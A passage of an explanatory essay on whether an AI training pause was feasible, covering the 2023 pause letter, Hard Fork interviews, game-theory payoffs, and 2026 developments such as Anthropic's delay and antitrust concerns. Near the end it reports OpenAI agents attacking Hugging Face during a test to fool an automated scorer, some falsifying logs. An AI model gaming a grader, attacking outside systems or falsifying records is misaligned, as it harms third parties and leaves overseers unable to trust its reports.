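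FLI asked for a verifiable pause, and verification can change this result by shortening the time a company can cheat undetected. Suppose the companies get these scores every month for six months, and each promises to pause until inspectors catch the other one training. If both keep the promise, each ends with 18. If B cheats from the first day and the inspectors catch it after a month, B gets 4 for that month, then 1 for each of the other five, because A has started training again. Its total is 9, half of what it would have got by pausing. Without inspectors, B might have hidden its training for the whole six months and ended with 24. With these scores, cheating from the start gives B a higher total than pausing only if B can hide it for more than four months.

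Even with verification, B could wait until the last month and cheat when A had no time left to respond, which would earn it 19. If A expects this, it has reason to cheat a month earlier, and the agreement can unravel back to the beginning. This is less likely in an open-ended pause because nobody knows which month is the last. FLI's "at least 6 months" may therefore help here, though it is a weakness in most other respects. Each company also has to believe at the outset that the other will stop.

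A government moratorium instead makes training less attractive. Suppose the government imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any company that trains. If its rival pauses, a company now earns 2 points by training and 3 by pausing. If its rival trains, it earns -1 by training and 0 by pausing. Pausing is better in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 point would work if the government always caught offenders. If it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points, so a moratorium also needs verification. A company in a country without a moratorium would escape the penalty, and the original problem would reappear between countries.

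Pichai was therefore right that Google could not achieve much by stopping alone, at least if the real incentives resembled these. But this does not show that a pause was impossible, because the letter asked for both of the things that could change the result. A company trapped in this way also has a good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. In the interview, Pichai did not ask for a moratorium or say that Google would pause if its competitors did.

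Roose's diagnosis depends on what Google wanted. The table assumes that both companies prefer a shared pause to a race. If Google's executives thought that a race would do more good than harm, or expected to win it, they would not have wanted to pause even if everyone else did. The obstacle would then be a disagreement about AI, which inspectors could not remove. At the other extreme, a company might fear its own next model so much that it would score a solo lead at only 2. It would then prefer to pause as long as its rival did, and a trustworthy promise might be enough.

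Neither host mentioned that Google may also have had less to lose from a pause than Pichai implied. FLI's letter asked labs to pause training only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Bard was running on one of Google's smaller models. If Google's best models were also behind GPT-4, the company could have kept training until it caught up.

### Ezra Klein a week later

Klein was the guest on 7 April. According to the notes to The New York Times' *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity*, he discussed the changes AI would bring, the failings of current business models and what government could do to achieve a good outcome. He had spent years talking to AI researchers, many of whom felt that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet to ignore" whatever the risks. That is another obstacle to a pause, since some researchers would want to continue even without pressure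 from competitors. The notes contain nothing about the pause letter or what Newton and Roose thought of slowing down.

Klein also discussed AI that day on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). According to the episode's description, he had "mixed feelings" about calls for a pause and found the incentives of companies and countries more worrying than rogue AI.

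Klein explained his thinking more fully in July, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has a podcast on large-scale risks. He was not commenting on the *Hard Fork* discussion, which was three months old, so the interview is evidence only of his own position. He wanted to slow AI down by "forcing it to be better". He did not think telling companies to slow down was a winning political position, but telling them to meet a standard before releasing a product might be. One such standard was interpretability, the ability to explain how a system reaches its results. He thought Congress could demand enough interpretability to make the major systems "null and void right now", because their makers did not know how to provide it.

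He also suggested making developers liable for harms they should have foreseen. A microwave manufacturer is not responsible if somebody uses the oven as a club, but it is responsible if the oven explodes when a child presses all the buttons. A company facing that liability would want to be very sure a model was safe before selling it.

Klein's approach has one advantage over Roose's imaginary email, because a law would also apply to a company's American competitors. But like violet teaming, it mostly takes effect at release, so a laboratory could keep training more powerful systems while it tried to meet the standard. A standard that nobody can meet is also close to a moratorium, and companies would quickly notice that. Klein himself was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He worried that a company might pass an audit and treat the result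 as proof of safety.

He was more pessimistic about timing. He expected Congress to act only after something had gone wrong, such as a death, a huge scam or the failure of critical infrastructure, and he described policy as "a lagging field". If he was right, a moratorium in the spring of 2023 was very unlikely, whatever its merits. He advised people who wanted regulation to have detailed proposals ready for when politicians came looking for them.

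### Did Roose take a side?

Roose is not on record in these weeks as either supporting or opposing the pause. His suggestion about the email may have been an interviewer's attempt to press a guest who had avoided a question, rather than a sign of support. He named the collective action problem as an obstacle but did not say whether he thought it could be overcome. He had written in his column on GPT-4 that competition might push a less careful laboratory to rush. That worry is consistent both with wanting a pause and with thinking that no one would observe it.

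The hosts did not return to the letter when they discussed the interview afterwards. Newton was struck by how modestly Pichai spoke about Bard. Roose was more interested in the "whiplash" Pichai had described, with some people urging Google to release everything it had and others warning it to be careful. He thought Pichai's job sounded very hard.

Roose may not have made up his mind. He told Longform, an interview podcast about journalism, that printed articles feel definitive, but on a podcast the hosts can admit they don't know what to make of something and say "ask me again in a month".

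## Have later events borne out what the hosts said?

No laboratory announced a pause. The six months proposed in the letter, counted from its date, ended on 22 September 2023. The day before, the Future of Life Institute published a set of statements, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". Tegmark warned that the "ongoing arms race risks global disaster", and wanted every concerned party represented at a summit that Britain was about to host.

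Roose had suggested that companies were unable to pause when he told Pichai that a pause was a collective action problem. An unwilling company would keep training even if all its rivals stopped. Events in 2023 did not settle whether "unable" or "unwilling" was the fairer word, because no company publicly offered to stop if the others did.

### Training went on

Pichai did not send the email that Roose had suggested. On 10 May 2023, less than six weeks after the *Hard Fork* interview came out, he told Google's developer conference that the company was already training its next model, Gemini. In December, Google reported that the largest version of Gemini had outscored GPT-4 on most standard tests, and it began selling access to that version in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, whose published scores also beat GPT-4's, on 4 March 2024, just under a year after GPT-4 came out.

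Altman said at an MIT event in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If he was right, the lab FLI most obviously had in mind was not then training the successor people feared. But he did not present this as a pause, and outsiders could not check it, so his statement gave Google little reason to hold back.

The prediction that companies would not pause without government involvement was Pichai's, though Roose supplied the reasoning. It held in 2023 and for some time afterwards. In August 2026 the technology writer M.G. Siegler noticed an apparent lull among the leading laboratories and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But he wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) that there were still no formal agreements to slow down. The closest were a White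 House plan to vet new models before wide release and a proposal for an industry standards body from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced something much closer to a pause. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

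No government had ordered the six-week delay, so it is no longer true that a leading company will never hold back a training run on its own. It is less clear whether the delay achieves much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

However, a company that delays alone can lose a good part of its lead and barely change when the first dangerous system arrives, because its rivals keep going. Pichai had objected on similar grounds to Google stopping alone. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so it should lose less than six weeks of progress.

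Anthropic had made the same objection earlier in 2026, saying that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay on the subject, quotes the statement. Six weeks of extra work on security is a narrower aim than FLI's, and a company can pursue it without anyone else's cooperation.

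Amodei wants legislation for anything larger. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements Amodei thinks a federal law should contain. Three concern oversight: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. The other two concern speed, and one is a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. The plan is much more detailed than FLI's, but it relies on governments for the same reason.

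Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with much of this but doubts the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice that competitors will feel pressure to copy. It stays at or near the front to do so, which also pushes competitors to go faster. He thinks the example isn't worth the added speed if Anthropic's own standards are too low, and that Anthropic could set it just as well from second place.

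### What would the companies be limiting?

On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In 2023, Altman had complained that FLI did not explain where a pause was needed, and he was now trying to explain it himself.

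The proposed measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity can miss large improvements, because developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make the model much better at its tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

Kapoor and Narayanan had raised a similar problem in 2023, arguing that limiting the size of models would miss gains made in other ways. Three and a half years later, the companies still had no agreed measure, and no inspector could enforce a limit without one. Roose's diagnosis leaves out that laboratories would still have to decide what counted as stopping, even if they all wanted to stop and trusted each other completely.

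### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Roose and Pichai had talked about coordination as a matter of incentives, but by 2026 it had also become a legal issue. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

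American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint pause could violate that rule, since subscribers would go on paying for older models. Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. But the subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. The suit is stronger evidence that coordination is legally risky than that these companies have coordinated.

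Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share the results of safety tests with little legal risk, but an agreement on when to train the next model is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits looks more like that kind of agreement, so Altman may need a waiver more than he suggested.

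A moratorium imposed by law would avoid most of this, because companies are not conspiring when they obey the same law. That is a second reason, separate from trust between laboratories, to think Pichai was right about needing governments.

It is less certain that coordination is the main obstacle. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. If three rivals all say they want to slow down but do not agree to do it, that supports Roose's diagnosis, though they could easily say so without meaning it. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it. In November, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development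 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company might behave like that whether it disliked the race or was happy to be in it. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic gave something up.

Foreign competition has become a harder problem too. FLI had argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Amodei now says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month halt by American companies alone could erase half or all of that lead. He thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back, and he supports bills in Congress meant to do that.

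### What did governments do with the six months?

Newton had called a pause "a minor request" and hoped that it would give a slow government time to decide on basic rules. There was no pause, but during the six months it would have lasted, Congress held hearings, the White House called emergency meetings, and the European Parliament toughened its draft of the AI Act. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to promise security testing before release and work on watermarks. The promises were voluntary and did not limit training.

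Marcus complained in FLI's September statement that "no new laws have passed." That was true of the United States and the European Union, but China's binding rules on public generative AI services had taken effect in August. Soon after the six months ended, President Biden signed an executive order in October that required developers to report very large training runs, and European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

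Newton was therefore right about how slowly governments work, but this is as much an argument against his remedy as for it. If Congress could not pass a law in six months, a six-month pause would probably have ended before the rules were ready. It is also hard to say how much of the activity the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have worried politicians even without the letter.

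Newton had hoped for several months without larger models to give the public breathing space, and something like that happened. For most of a year, no company released a model that was clearly stronger than GPT-4, and few people seem to have minded. But this was an accident of development schedules. Companies had not promised it, so schools and regulators could not plan around it. Meanwhile, Google was training its next-generation model, Gemini.

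A real pause with a public end date could have given Congress a deadline, or the calm could have removed the pressure to act. Nobody can tell which, because no pause took place. A halt in 2023 might also have delayed every later model by up to six months, or by less if laboratories had used the time to prepare and then caught up. Any such delay would have postponed both AI's recent advances in mathematics and its recent accidents.

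One of those accidents has partly tested Klein's prediction that Congress would act only after something went wrong. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. By 10 September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

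### What Newton and Roose have said since

Newton, who did not know in 2023 whether AI would cause havoc, has become more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026), published on 31 August 2026, he recalled interviewing the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Helen Toner three years earlier. He wrote that several of the scenarios they had warned about "have become nonfiction".

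Newton also corrected his earlier belief that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Cotra and two other researchers, whom OpenAI had given access, found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers. Most of those that attacked were looking for ways to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check their methods. Some also tried to falsify the logs of what they had done. The subheading of Newton's column, "The AI industry is begging for a slowdown. Maybe we should listen?", was more tentative than the title of his 2023 column, which said the industry "really should slow down a little".

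In *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), published on 10 September, Newton called AI companies flawed messengers because people could reasonably suspect them of marketing or of trying to shape regulation in their own favour. He still thought their warnings should be taken seriously. Discussing the Sanders and Casar bill, he agreed with Sanders that companies were losing control of their technology, but thought it unclear whether the bill had much chance of passing Congress. This brought him a little closer to Roose's question of whether a pause could happen, which he had barely discussed in 2023.

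Roose's opinion of a pause is still unknown. The closest thing to a later statement is *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026), which he and Newton wrote on 22 October. They promised to take warnings of catastrophe seriously because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They also said that they had always resisted being "doomer *journalists*" and that nothing about AI's future was inevitable. This describes how they mean to cover AI, and someone could accept all of it while opposing a pause.

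Neither host is known to have responded to Amodei's announcement. Newton's column that day, *Was 2026 ‘peak newsletter’?* (Newton, 2026), was about the newsletter business. *Machine Gods* comes out on Wednesdays and Fridays, so they may well have discussed the delay there later that week.

Both hosts had ties to companies in the story. The Times, which then employed Roose, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. Newton disclosed in his August and September columns that he has a connection to Anthropic through his fiancé. That connection matters more now that Anthropic's chief executive is leading the calls for a slowdown and may profit from one. But Newton had supported a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had not endorsed the idea.
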